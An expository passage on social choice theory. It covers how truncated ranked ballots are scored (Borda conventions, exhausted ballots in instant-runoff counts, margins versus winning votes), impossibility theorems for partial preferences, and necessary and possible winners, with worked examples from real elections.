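Tying the unranked candidates for last assumes that the voter is indifferent among them and that she prefers every ranked candidate to every unranked one. A voter who ranks three of five candidates states three strict preferences. Tying the other two for last adds six more, plus a tie between those two. In general, a ballot that ranks k of n candidates contains k(k−1)/2 stated preferences, and the tie for last adds k(n−k) more. If a voter ranks only one candidate, all the strict preferences that officials count are added ones. These added preferences are probably right in most cases, since most single-choice voters in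 the New York poll that FairVote reported liked only that candidate.

The added preferences can also be wrong. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots*, model a voter who sees the options one at a time, as on an online voting platform. She ranks an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything she has seen so far. Suppose she finds four options acceptable, prefers them in the order A, B, C, D, and sees them in the order C, A, B, D. She ranks C, then A, and passes over B and D because A is better. Her ballot is A > C, which the bottom-tie reading counts as a vote for C over B, even though she prefers B. If she had seen A first, she would have ranked only A.

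In this model the voter's favourite is always at the top of her ballot, whatever the order of presentation. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that a rule is immune to the order if and only if it uses only first choices. Any set of ballots could come from voters who saw the options from worst to best. The same voters would have submitted only their favourites if they had seen those first. An immune rule must pick the same winner in both cases, so it cannot depend on anything below first place. Plurality voting is therefore immune, but the Borda count and all Condorcet methods are not.

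The theorem's conditions are strict, since the result must be the same under every possible order and voters are assumed never to return to an option they passed over. A voter with a printed list of candidates can easily go back to one. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou suggest that more rules would meet the requirement if only some orders were allowed.

### Borda points for a short ballot

The Borda count must assign points to every candidate, including those a voter leaves unranked. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) compares three conventions for doing this. Fox and Bruyns give one point for last place instead of zero, which does not change the result when every ballot is complete. The table shows the points under each convention when a voter ranks three of five candidates.

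| Convention | Points | Total | Sum of the gaps in all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5, 4, 3, 0, 0 | 12 | 28 |
| Modified | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Averaged | 5, 4, 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 15 | 19 |
| Complete ballot, for comparison | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 15 | 20 |

The averaged count divides the unused points equally among the unranked candidates. If a ballot ranks k of n candidates, each unranked candidate gets (n−k+1)/2 points, which is the midrank of a tie for last place, converted to points.

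Fox and Bruyns prefer the averaged count because every ballot then awards the same total. But the total is a poor measure of influence, since an extra point for every candidate would raise it without changing any result. Results depend only on the gaps between candidates' points. Measured by those gaps, this short ballot has more influence than a complete one under the untreated count, although its total is lower. It has less under the modified count. Theorists have used axioms to derive some weights based on ballot size.

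Each convention also gives voters a different incentive:

- **Untreated.** Adding a fourth name gives that candidate two points and does nothing for the first three. A voter helps her favourite most by ranking nobody else, which is called bullet voting. If everyone does this, the Borda count becomes a plurality vote.
- **Modified.** Adding a name gives the new candidate one point and everyone already on the ballot one more. The favourite keeps the same lead over the new candidate and gains a point on those still unranked. Leaving names off therefore never helps the favourite, but voters have a reason to rank candidates they know nothing about.
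- **Averaged.** A voter who prefers A > B > C > D > E but ranks only A lowers B from 4 points to 2.5 and C from 3 to 2.5. She also raises D from 2 to 2.5 and E from 1 to 2.5. This helps A if the main rival is B and hurts A if it is E.

### The conventions in 421 American elections

Fox and Bruyns recounted the ballots from 421 ranked elections held in the United States between 2004 and 2023. Besides the three conventions, they tested two versions with larger point gaps between the top ranks. With six candidates, a complete ballot awards 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1 points in the quadratic version and 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 in the exponential version. Both divide the unused points equally among unranked candidates.

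The table shows how often each problem occurred, as a percentage of the elections Fox and Bruyns could check for it. The first row, for example, covers the 228 elections in which a candidate had a majority of first places.

| Problem | Untreated | Modified | Averaged | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate with most first places (over half) loses | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
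| A candidate with over half the last places wins | 1.8 | Impossible | Impossible | 0 | 0 |
| The Condorcet winner loses | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Voters could elect their favourite by shortening their ballots | 46.6 | Impossible | 22.3 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Voters could elect a compromise by moving it to first place | 10 | 20.4 | 13.8 | 16.6 | 17.6 |
| Removing some losing candidates changes the winner | 3.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

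All five versions chose the same winner in 384 of the elections, or 91 percent. They differ most in their vulnerability to strategic truncation, where voters leave off candidates they could have ranked. Truncation could have changed the winner in nearly half the elections under the untreated count and in none under the modified count. To change a winner this way, enough voters would have had to identify the right rival and act together. The voters were also taking part in instant-runoff elections, so they had little reason to cast the short ballots that the untreated count rewards.

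In a 2018 two-candidate council race in San Leandro, California, the untreated count would have elected the candidate fewer voters preferred. Aguilar had 11,902 first places and Thomas had 11,358, but 4,936 voters ranked only Thomas and 4,332 ranked only Aguilar. A ballot with one name gives its candidate a two-point lead, while a ballot with both names gives a one-point lead, so Thomas would have won by 30,286 points to 30,226. With two candidates, a blank and a second place express the same preference, and the other conventions treat them the same.

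The averaged count did worse in a 2022 election for the Alaska House of Representatives. Vance had 52 percent of the first-place votes, and 3,907 of her 4,960 supporters ranked nobody else. The averaged count would have given her main rival, Flora, 1.5 points from each of those 3,907 ballots, and Flora would have won by 92.5 points. If 186 of the 735 voters who ranked Vance first and Flora second had left Flora off, Flora would have lost half a point on each ballot and Vance would have won. The untreated count elects Vance without such strategic voting, because it gives Flora nothing from the 3,907 ballots that ranked only Vance.

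### Optimistic and pessimistic scoring

In *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, Lieberman and Jones (2026) compare two other ways to score unranked candidates. Pessimistic scoring gives each of them the points for last place, and optimistic scoring gives each the points for the next free place. On the scale used above, a ballot that ranks three of five candidates awards 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1 points under the pessimistic method and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 under the optimistic one. The averaged count always gives unranked candidates a score halfway between these two, and the untreated count gives them fewer points than either.

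Their example of pessimistic scoring has five candidates, two seats and five voters. They use the usual Borda scale, with four points for first place and none for last.

| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c |
| 2 | a > b > c |
| 3 | b > d |
| 4 | c > b > e |
| 5 | c > a |

Candidate b gets 13 points, c gets 12 and a gets 11, so b and c win. Voter 1's honest ranking is a first, b second and c third. If she leaves c off her ballot, c drops to 10 points and her two favourites, a and b, win instead.

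Optimistic scoring can instead tempt voters to rank candidates they have no opinion about. For example, suppose voter 1 ranks a > b and has no opinion about the other three candidates, who each get two points from her. The other ballots are a > b > e > d > c, b > e > a > d > c and e > c > b > d > a. Candidate b has 12 points, e has 11 and a has 10, so b and e win the two seats. If voter 1 adds c, d and e to her ballot in that order, e loses the two points she gave it and a takes the second seat. Ranking a rival lower than one honestly would to help a favourite is called burying.

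A voting rule satisfies later-no-harm if adding names to the end of a ballot can't hurt anyone already on it, and later-no-help if it can't help them. Lieberman and Jones prove that pessimistic Borda scoring satisfies only later-no-help and optimistic scoring only later-no-harm. The single transferable vote (STV), which Scotland uses, satisfies both. Under STV, a ballot counts for a later choice only after every earlier choice has been elected or eliminated, so later names can't affect the earlier choices' chances.

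Lieberman and Jones think later-no-help matters more when voters don't know all the candidates, because honest short ballots then leave plenty of room for burying. They think later-no-harm matters more for a panel of critics who know every candidate and might otherwise hurt their favourites by ranking every candidate. Their results are theoretical and don't show how often these strategies would succeed or backfire.

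The method of scoring unranked candidates can also affect research findings. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) simulates elections with short ballots and counts how often instant-runoff voting elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score. In each of eight voter models, the rates under averaged, optimistic and pessimistic scoring differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Such elections were rare, though, so even a small gap could be a large relative difference. In one model, the rate was 0.4 percent under optimistic scoring and 1.0 percent under pessimistic scoring.

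### Margins or winning votes

When unranked candidates are treated as tied for last, the averaged count depends only on margins. Ding and colleagues characterise rules that depend only on margins by two conditions when rankings may contain any ties. For ordinary election ballots, where ties occur only at the bottom, they add a third condition, Preferential Equality. This requires that if two voters both rank x immediately above y, swapping x and y has the same effect whichever voter does it.

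They prove a similar theorem for ballots on which unranked candidates are not comparable to anyone. In one of its conditions, two voters start with the same short ballot, then one adds all her unranked candidates above the ranked ones and the other adds them below in the reverse order. The result must stay the same, because each new preference of one voter cancels a new preference of the other.

Pairwise rules that go beyond margins can treat short ballots differently. The minimax rule elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the smallest. The size of a defeat can be its margin or the number of voters who prefer the winner of that contest, called the winning votes. When every ballot is complete, the two measures always agree, because more winning votes mean a larger margin. They can disagree in an election like this one, with 20 voters:

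| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 8 | A > B > C |
| 3 | B > C > A |
| 2 | C > A > B |
| 7 | C |

Treating unranked candidates as tied for last gives a cycle:

| Contest | Votes | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 10 to 3 | 7 | 10 |
| B beats C | 11 to 9 | 2 | 11 |
| C beats A | 12 to 8 | 4 | 12 |

Each candidate loses to one other. C's defeat is the smallest if measured by margin, and B's is the smallest if measured by winning votes. If unranked candidates are treated as not comparable to C, the seven short ballots no longer count and A beats both rivals. The same 20 ballots can therefore elect any of the three candidates.

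Now suppose six of the seven voters who ranked only C fill in the rest of their ballots, three with A second and three with B second. A's margin over B is still 7, but A now has 13 winning votes in that contest. B's defeat becomes the largest by winning votes, and C wins under both measures. Under winning votes, then, C's supporters have a reason to rank more candidates even if they have no preference between A and B.

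Ding and colleagues also cite positive involvement in favour of margins. Under this condition, adding a voter who ranks a winning candidate first must not make that candidate lose. Minimax satisfies it with margins but not with winning votes.

The margins and winning-votes versions of minimax choose the same winner whenever a Condorcet winner exists. In the online polls without one, they chose different winners 9 percent of the time. Political elections very rarely lack a Condorcet winner, but the 2021 race for Minneapolis's second ward had none. Voters in that race could rank only three of the five candidates. The margins version elects Arab, and the winning-votes version elects Worlobah, who won the city's instant-runoff count by fewer than 20 votes.

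### Exhausted ballots

Instant-runoff voting is the single-winner form of STV. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, move that candidate's ballots to each voter's next remaining choice, and repeat until someone has a majority of the ballots still in the count. A ballot is exhausted, and leaves the count, when it ranks none of the remaining candidates. Like the bottom-tie reading, removing the ballot treats the voter as indifferent between those candidates.

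When some ballots are exhausted, the winner may lack a majority of all the ballots. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) gives the example of Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. Mary Peltola won with 91,265 votes, but a majority of all the ballots would have been 94,286. The study reports a concern that such results undermine the method's legitimacy, especially for voters whose ballots were exhausted. The concern is strongest when a limit on rankings caused the exhaustion, because those voters may have had a preference they had no room to record.

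Alaska's exhausted ballots could in principle have changed the winner. In Fox and Bruyns's profile, 11,181 voters ranked only Nick Begich, who finished third, and Peltola's final lead over Sarah Palin was about 5,070. Among Begich's supporters who ranked a second candidate, 64 percent chose Palin. If the 11,181 had split the same way, Palin would have gained about 3,060 votes on Peltola and still lost, because she needed roughly 73 percent of them to win.

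Short ballots don't necessarily become exhausted. In New York's 2025 Democratic primary for mayor, 22 percent of voters ranked only one candidate, but many of them chose a finalist. The NYC Board of Elections' *DEM Mayor Citywide* (2025) lists 55,332 inactive ballots by the last round. That is about 5 percent of the 1,071,730 valid first choices listed by Akashic, a website that republishes the official results.

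Exhaustion can be much higher when there are many candidates and several seats. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) found that it rose from under 1 percent in the early rounds to 47 percent by the final eliminations in Portland's district elections. The gap a losing candidate had to close averaged only 30 percent of the number of exhausted ballots. But to replace one of the three winners, a candidate would need those voters to prefer her to all three. The study concluded, after completing the ballots under five models, that this requirement makes the results more robust.

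Official counts of inactive ballots may include ballots that were not exhausted. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Counting by the Book* that an Alaskan ballot also becomes inactive if the voter gives two candidates the same rank and the count reaches that rank, or if she skips two ranks in a row. One voter in 2022 ranked Begich first, second and third, and Palin fourth. Under state regulations, officials disregard the repeated rankings. If the second and third ranks then count as skipped, the ballot becomes inactive once Begich is eliminated. Otherwise it goes to Palin.

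Horowitz wrote the counting rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and compared her interpretation with a program that reproduces the published results. Across 115 contests, the two versions treated 75 ballots differently, but this changed no winners. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, however, officials declared the wrong winner because their software was set up incorrectly for some mismarked ballots.

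### Filling in short ballots

Researchers can also study the effect of blanks by filling them in and counting again. They can find which candidates would win under at least one completion of the ballots or under every completion, or they can construct one plausible set of complete ballots. Bardal and colleagues constructed such a set for the 1,070 Scottish elections, guided by longer ballots with the same opening choices.

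Suppose ten voters stop after A > B > C, and 38 others begin the same way but continue. Nine of the 38 rank D next, twelve rank E and seventeen rank F. The researchers would add D to two of the short ballots, E to three and F to five. They repeated this one place at a time until too few longer ballots remained, then filled any remaining places at random.

Researchers completed the ballots to find out whether short ballots explain why a standard test of proportional representation rules out so few results. The test applies when a large enough group of voters all rank the same set of candidates above everyone else. With three seats, for instance, a group with a third of the voters must get at least one of its candidates elected. In 27.5 percent of the original elections, no group was large enough to rule out any possible set of winners. Completing the ballots lowered this share only to 21.8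 percent, so disagreement among voters was a more important cause than short ballots.

A 2022 election in Glasgow shows why the change was small. Two Labour candidates together received 38.4 percent of the first places, but only 31.3 percent of voters ranked both of them above everyone else. Most of the other Labour supporters had ranked a candidate from another party between the two. Few had stopped after one name, so completing the ballots raised the figure only to 32.4 percent, still short of a third.

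Completing the ballots had a larger effect on a method that fills each seat with a separate instant-runoff count and so favours the majority. This method failed the test in 9 elections with the original ballots and in 55 with the completed ones, because many groups large enough to deserve a seat did not show up in the short ballots.

These results depend on the assumption that voters who stopped ranking would have ranked the remaining candidates the way voters who continued did. The New York poll gives some reason to doubt this. A voter who ranks a second candidate probably likes that candidate, so her ballot may be a poor guide to the preferences of someone who stopped because she liked no one else.

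## What axioms allow when individuals submit partial orders

Adding missing comparisons to a ballot assumes that the voter has preferences she didn't write down, but some people don't have them. The councillor who couldn't compare the library with the pool had considered both, so ranking them for her would credit her with an opinion she lacks. Social choice theorists have therefore asked which aggregation rules are defensible if unordered pairs stay unordered. They state axioms, which are conditions a fair rule should meet, and work out which rules satisfy them.

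### Arrow's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* starts from a general question: which procedures can turn people's preferences into a social ordering of the options from better to worse? In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered people who may declare ties but must compare every pair, and set four conditions:

- The rule accepts every combination of individual preferences and always returns a complete and transitive social ordering.
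- If everyone strictly prefers a to b, so does society. This is the unanimity or Pareto condition.
- Society's ordering of a and b depends only on how individuals order a and b. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference society adopts.

With at least two people and three options, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority comparisons fail because they can form a cycle, and the Borda count fails independence. In the earlier profile of 21 voters, B led C by 44 Borda points to 38. If the seven voters who ranked B > D > C > A had put C above D, C would have scored 45 and overtaken B, although no voter had changed the order of B and C.

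### The unanimity rule

A rule can meet the last three conditions if the social ordering may leave pairs unordered. The unanimity rule, also called the Pareto rule, ranks *a* at least as high as *b* exactly when everyone does. The resulting ordering is transitive because each person's preferences are, and nobody is a dictator because anyone else can block a social preference by disagreeing.

The drawback is that the rule orders few pairs. For the 21 voters, it orders only one pair out of six, B over D. It ranks no alternative above A, B or C, so it gives no way to choose among them.

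Here a tie lets other people's preferences decide a pair, but if anyone finds the pair incomparable, it stays unordered for society. Ruth and Karl on their own would order five of the six pairs of projects. Karl ties the library with the pool, so Ruth's preference for the library prevails, and the same happens with the park and the theatre. Only the park and the pool stay unordered, because Ruth and Karl disagree about them. Omar stated only that the pool is better than the park. If he joins them and finds every other pair incomparable, all five orderings disappear. For example, he doesn't consider the library at least as good as the theatre, so society can't either. The park and the pool remain unordered too, so society orders no pair.

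### Oligarchies

Other rules can order more pairs, but only by giving fewer people a say. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, kept Arrow's assumptions about individuals and dropped only the requirement that the social ordering be complete. He proved that any rule satisfying unanimity and independence then has exactly one oligarchy. If all members of this group strictly prefer a to b, society ranks a above b. If even one member does, society can't rank b at least as high as a. When two members have opposite strict preferences over a pair, it therefore stays unordered.

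To see why, call a group decisive if society adopts every strict preference that all its members share. The whole population is decisive by unanimity, so some smallest decisive group exists. Suppose some of its members prefer a to b, yet society considers b at least as good as a. Independence lets us place a third option, c, wherever we like without disturbing that judgement:

| People | Position of c |
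|---|---|
| Members who prefer a to b | Below a, above b |
| All other members | Below both |
| Everyone outside the group | Above b |

All the members prefer a to c, so society does too. Since society considers b at least as good as a, it must also prefer b to c. But only the "other members" prefer b to c, so they have prevailed against everyone else. A standard lemma shows that a group able to do this for one pair is decisive for every pair, so the "other members" are themselves decisive, which contradicts the choice of the smallest decisive group.

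An oligarchy with one member is a dictatorship. At the other extreme, Weymark showed that only the unanimity rule remains if the rule must treat everyone alike and satisfy a stronger Pareto condition, under which one person's strict preference settles a pair when nobody opposes it. Sharing power among more people leaves more pairs undecided. If members ranked the options at random without ties, an oligarchy of three would settle a quarter of the pairs on average, and an oligarchy of ten would settle one in 512.

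### When individuals leave pairs unordered too

*Aggregating partially ordered preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) lets both individuals and society leave pairs unordered. It defines a weak dictator as an individual such that whenever she prefers a to b, society either also prefers a to b or ranks the two as incomparable. Every individual is a weak dictator under the unanimity rule.

Their theorem requires at least two people and three options. Individuals may submit any transitive incomplete preferences, but in the social ordering, either all the options that nothing beats must tie with one another, or all the options that beat nothing must tie. Any rule that always returns such an ordering and satisfies unanimity and independence has a weak dictator.

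The proof follows one option, b, from the bottom to the top. In the case where the bottom options always tie, everyone starts with b alone at the bottom, so society ranks b last too. People then move b to the top of their orderings one at a time, and once all have done so, unanimity requires society to rank b first.

b can't pass through the middle on the way. If society considered a at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, everyone could raise c above a without changing how they order b against either. Independence would preserve both social judgements, so a would be at least as good as c, but unanimity would put c above a. So b must jump from bottom to top when one particular person moves it.

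Suppose this pivotal person now ranks a above b and b above c, while the others order a and c however they like. Everyone's views on a and b match those just before the jump, when b was at the bottom, so society prefers a to b. Their views on b and c match those just after it, so society doesn't prefer c to b. If society considered c at least as good as a, it would prefer c to b, so it can't contradict the pivotal person about a and c. Repeating the argument with other options shows that the same person is pivotal each time.

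The restriction on the social ordering is strong. Even the unanimity rule violates it for the 21 voters, since A, B and C are all unbeaten and incomparable. Eisermann (2018), in *Arrovian juntas*, replaces it with a slightly stronger unanimity condition, under which society must consider a at least as good as b if everyone does. Apart from a trivial rule that ties all the options, every rule that satisfies this condition and independence has an oligarchy. Adding Pini and colleagues' restriction would shrink the oligarchy to one person, a full dictator, because two members with exactly opposite rankings would leave every pair unordered.

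Eisermann also shows that an oligarch can veto a comparison by not making it. An indifferent oligarch may instead leave the decision to other voters. In one example, voters 1 and 2 decide together, but voter 1 decides alone if voter 2 is indifferent, and voters 2 and 3 must agree if voter 1 is indifferent.

A veto makes sense for a member who has studied two options and can't compare them, but not for one who was never asked about them. Pini and colleagues treat unordered pairs as incomparable and leave unknown preferences for later work. They also prove that choosing only winners, instead of ranking all the options, doesn't avoid the problem. If any option can be the sole winner and nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences, the winners always include at least one of the options that one particular person ranks nothing above.

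### Complete results from incomplete lists

A town that can fund only one project can't leave its top two projects unranked against each other. For this reason, Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, require a complete social ranking without ties, even when individuals rank only some of the options. This requirement makes independence so demanding that even a dictatorship can violate it.

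Suppose Ines is a dictator with no opinions yet, and the town's rule defaults to library > pool > park. She then says only that the park is better than the library. Nobody's view of the library and the pool has changed, or of the pool and the park, so independence keeps the library above the pool and the pool above the park. Transitivity then puts the library above the park, which contradicts the only preference Ines has stated.

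Some rules still satisfy unanimity and independence on a limited set of profiles, but they can behave strangely. In one of Puppe and Tasnádi's examples, one voter ranks b > c > a, the other ranks only b > a, and society ranks c > b > a. When the second voter adds c at the top of her list, c drops to second place. Puppe and Tasnádi exclude such cases by adding a condition called information monotonicity. If society ranks a above b, and one person extends her list and the longer list ranks a above b, society must keep that order. When there are three or more options and every combination of lists is allowed, no rule satisfies unanimity, independence and information monotonicity together.

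### Limiting what people can submit

All these impossibility results rely on a wide range of possible profiles. Majority rule can work if people's preferences are similar enough, or if everyone makes few comparisons.

Pini and colleagues use a strict version of majority rule for preferences without ties. Society prefers a to b only if more than half the group does, including in the total those who find the two incomparable. They prove that this rule satisfies unanimity and independence and has no weak dictator under either of two restrictions.

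One restriction requires that, however we complete the records, every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. This suits similar records with few gaps. The restriction fails if one person ranks all three options and two others say nothing about them, because the completions could then form a cycle.

The other restriction suits people who make very few comparisons. Nobody may rank three options in a row, and if people make two comparisons among any three options, those comparisons must have the same shape for everyone, either one option above the other two or one below them. This works mainly because if society preferred a to b and b to c, more than half the group would hold each preference, so at least one person would hold both and would have ranked three options in a row, which the restriction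 forbids. Records like Ines's, with one comparison each, always qualify. But if 100 people each compare one of six pairs, society orders a pair only when at least 51 of them compared that pair and agreed on the order.

Puppe and Tasnádi get a complete ranking by filling in the gaps in voters' records. Their main example is a single-peaked profile, in which the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the farther it is from her favourite in either direction. If a fixed completion method always makes the records single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority rule on the completed records gives a transitive ranking. This procedure treats voters alike and satisfies unanimity and information monotonicity, but independence holds only for pairs that everyone compared.

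The method used to complete the rankings can still change the winner. Suppose three residents consider a small, a medium and a large library. The first says small is better than medium, the second says medium is better than large, and the third says large is better than medium. If preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks medium last, so the first resident's ranking must be small > medium > large and the third's must be large > medium > small. The second resident's ranking can be completed in three ways, and the majority ranking always matches hers because the other two are opposites. Small therefore wins if the method places it above medium in her ranking, even though she never mentioned small.

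### Should people who compare more count for more?

Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, study rules that give each comparison a weight depending only on how many comparisons the person reports. A person's comparisons need not cover every pair or be transitive, but they can't form a cycle. The rule returns the complete ranking that agrees with the greatest total weight of reported comparisons. If everyone ranks everything, all the weights are equal and the result is the Kemeny consensus.

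Their first axiom, restricted majoritarianism, applies to two options that nobody compares with anything else. If more people prefer a to b than b to a, every ranking the rule returns must put a above b. Suppose two residents report only that the library is better than the park. Three others report that the park is better than the library and the pool better than the theatre. If every comparison has equal weight, the park wins by three to two. If each person instead divides a total weight of 1 equally among her comparisons, the library wins by 2 to 1.5, against the majority.

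Only equal weights always satisfy this axiom. Suppose n people with short records prefer a to b, and n + 1 people with long records prefer b to a. For the majority to win, a comparison in a short record must weigh less than (n + 1)/n times one in a long record. That has to hold for every n, so comparisons in short records can't weigh more than those in long records. Swapping the groups shows that they can't weigh less either.

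The second axiom, splitting, requires that if several people report different comparisons that don't conflict, the result stays the same when each of them submits the combined list instead. Suppose one resident says the library is better than the park, another says the reverse, and a third says the pool is better than the theatre. The library and the park tie. The second and third residents then agree to each submit both of their comparisons. With equal weights, the park now beats the library by two to one. If each comparison in a record of two has half the usual weight, the tie remains.

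When k people with one comparison each make a pact, each comparison appears in k records of size k. Its total weight stays the same only if each appearance has a weight proportional to 1/k. The normalised distance uses the same weighting to equalise judges. This weighting works for any pact between people with equally long records, but no weighting works for every pact. If the third resident had made two comparisons, a pact with the second would have put three comparisons in each of their records. The second resident's preference for the park would then have had a total weight of two thirds, and the library would have won.

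No weighting satisfies both restricted majoritarianism and splitting. In peer grading, for example, a student who ranks three of twenty submissions compares 3 pairs, and one who ranks all twenty compares 190. If every comparison has equal weight, the second student has about 63 times as much total influence. Weighting each comparison by the inverse of the number of comparisons the student makes equalizes their total influence, but each of the first student's comparisons then counts about 63 times as much as each of the second's.

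As with distances, equal weights per comparison suit people who judge independently, and inverse weights suit cases where someone else decided how much each person read. With equal weights, the majority also always prevails on an isolated pair. But in a council, members who care about different issues can trade votes, and under equal weights they gain by reporting preferences they don't hold.

Inverse weights also make a person's influence depend on how she writes her record. If she reports a over b and b over c, each comparison has a weight of one half. If she also reports a over c, which already follows from the other two, each weight falls to one third.

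### Unanimous doubt

The unanimity condition discussed so far covers only preferences that people state. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) adds a condition for shared doubts. If nobody considers one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. The paper uses Bewley's model, in which every probability a person finds plausible must support her judgement.

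In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo with a reform. The status quo gives each a utility of 0. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in state A, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in state B. Both consider any probability of state A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible.

| Probability of state A | Ann's expected utility from the reform | Bob's | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −50 | 10 | −20 |
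| 0.5 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −50 | −20 |

Neither Ann nor Bob considers the status quo at least as good as the reform, because each would gain from the reform at some plausible probability. Under the new condition, society therefore cannot consider the status quo at least as good either. But a society that averages their utilities must prefer the status quo, whatever probabilities it uses. Ann and Bob agree only because their opposite tastes make them worry about opposite probabilities. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

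Kurata and Nakamura prove that the problem arises whenever tastes are diverse enough, meaning that each person strictly ranks some pair of outcomes between which everyone else is indifferent. Society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and two or more people can have positive weight only if they all assign the same exact probability to every state. Otherwise only one person's tastes count. The ordinary Pareto condition is less restrictive, since it lets society give weight to everyone as long as their sets of probabilities share at least one member. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies the related problem of people who, like the councillor, have several utility functions.

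The impossibility disappears if the condition applies only when people's tastes over the relevant outcomes don't conflict. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so its expected payoff is positive only if A's probability is above 0.7. Ann considers 0.6 to 0.8 plausible and Bob 0.2 to 0.3, so neither considers the reform at least as good as the status quo. The weaker condition requires that, for any probability in Ann's range and any in Bob's, society's set of probabilities include a weighted average of the two. Any single probability from 0.3 to 0.6 meets this requirement, and a society that uses one keeps the status quo. Without the condition, society could use only Ann's highest probability, 0.8, and carry out a reform that neither politician endorses.

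## Outcomes that hold however the gaps are filled

The unanimity rule ranks one option above another only when every person does. An analyst can be equally cautious about gaps in people's records by accepting an outcome only if it holds however the gaps are filled.

Konczak and Lang define necessary and possible winners in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*. A necessary winner wins under every way of completing all the records, and a possible winner wins under at least one. A candidate who ties for first place counts as a winner.

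Suppose three voters rank three candidates, and the Borda count gives 2, 1 and 0 points. Voter 1 ranks a > b > c, voter 2 ranks b > a > c, and voter 3 says only that c is better than b. Her record has three completions, which lead to these totals:

| Voter 3's ranking | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > c > b | 5 | 3 | 1 | a |
| c > a > b | 4 | 3 | 2 | a |
| c > b > a | 3 | 4 | 2 | b |
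| Blanks entered as ties | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | a |

Both a and b are possible winners, and there is no necessary winner. Entering voter 3's blanks as ties makes a the winner and hides that b would win if she ranked a last.

Asking voter 3 to compare a with b would settle the election, because whichever she prefers wins. Asking her to compare a with c might not, because if she prefers c, two completions with different winners remain. Konczak and Lang show that further questions are unnecessary exactly when the possible winners and the necessary winners are the same.

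The definitions also cover votes that haven't arrived and candidates who enter late. Under plurality voting, a candidate is a necessary winner once her lead is at least as large as the number of votes still to come. *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* (Lang, 2020) gives an example with a late candidate. Of twelve voters, five rank a first, four rank b first and three rank c first, and then y joins. Ties are broken in the order a, b, c, y. Candidate b can still win if y takes two or three first places from a. Candidate c can't win, because y would have to take so many first places from a and b that y would win instead.

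### Gaps that have no answer

Konczak and Lang call a gap epistemic if the voter has a complete preference that the analyst only partly knows, and intrinsic if she refuses to compare the options. They consider their definitions better suited to epistemic gaps.

*Incompleteness and Incomparability in Preference Aggregation* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2007) allows both kinds of gap in the same profile. It uses "incompleteness" for comparisons that are still unknown, for example because the questioning hasn't finished, and "incomparability" for pairs that a person can't compare, like the councillor's library and pool.

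If voter 3, like the councillor, could not compare a with b or c, none of the three completions would describe her preferences. Calling b a possible winner would then be misleading, because no further answer from her could make b win.

### Why one check is easier than the other

A blank ballot with ten candidates can be completed in 3,628,800 ways, and two blank ballots can be completed in about 13 trillion. That is too many to check one at a time, so the definitions are useful only if they can be applied without listing every completion.

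Under scoring rules, which give points for each position as the Borda count does, an analyst can quickly check whether a candidate is a necessary winner. For each rival, the analyst completes every voter's record in the way that most favours the rival over the candidate, then adds up the rival's point advantages. The records don't constrain each other, so each can be completed separately. If the sum is positive for any rival, the candidate isn't a necessary winner. In the three-voter example, b's greatest possible advantages over a are −1, +1 and +1 points, so b can finish one point ahead.

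For a candidate to be a possible winner, there must be a single completion in which no rival beats her, and a completion that keeps one rival's score low may raise another's. Suppose x, y and z each have one first place under plurality voting, and a fourth voter prefers both y and z to x but hasn't said which of the two she ranks first. Her vote must go to y or z, so either one can stay at one vote, but not both, and the one who gets her vote beats x.

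Konczak and Lang overlooked this problem. They compared a candidate's best possible score with each rival's worst possible score, a test that would count x as a possible winner, and concluded that possible winners are easy to find under every scoring rule. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2011) corrected the mistake and showed that finding possible winners is NP-hard for the Borda count, even if no voter leaves more than four pairs undetermined.

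Checking whether a candidate x could win remains easy under plurality. The analyst gives x every first place that x could have, then tries to distribute the other voters' first places so that no rival gets more than x. This is like assigning jobs to workers who can each do a limited number, a problem with well-known fast solutions. The same approach works for the veto rule, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places. Under other scoring rules, moving one candidate can change several candidates' scores at once, so the method does not carry over directly.

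### Restricted kinds of record

Simpler records sometimes make the problem easier. *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues, 2020) collects the known results for several rules, including 2-approval, which gives a point to each of a voter's top two candidates. In the table, "easy" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and "hard" means NP-complete.

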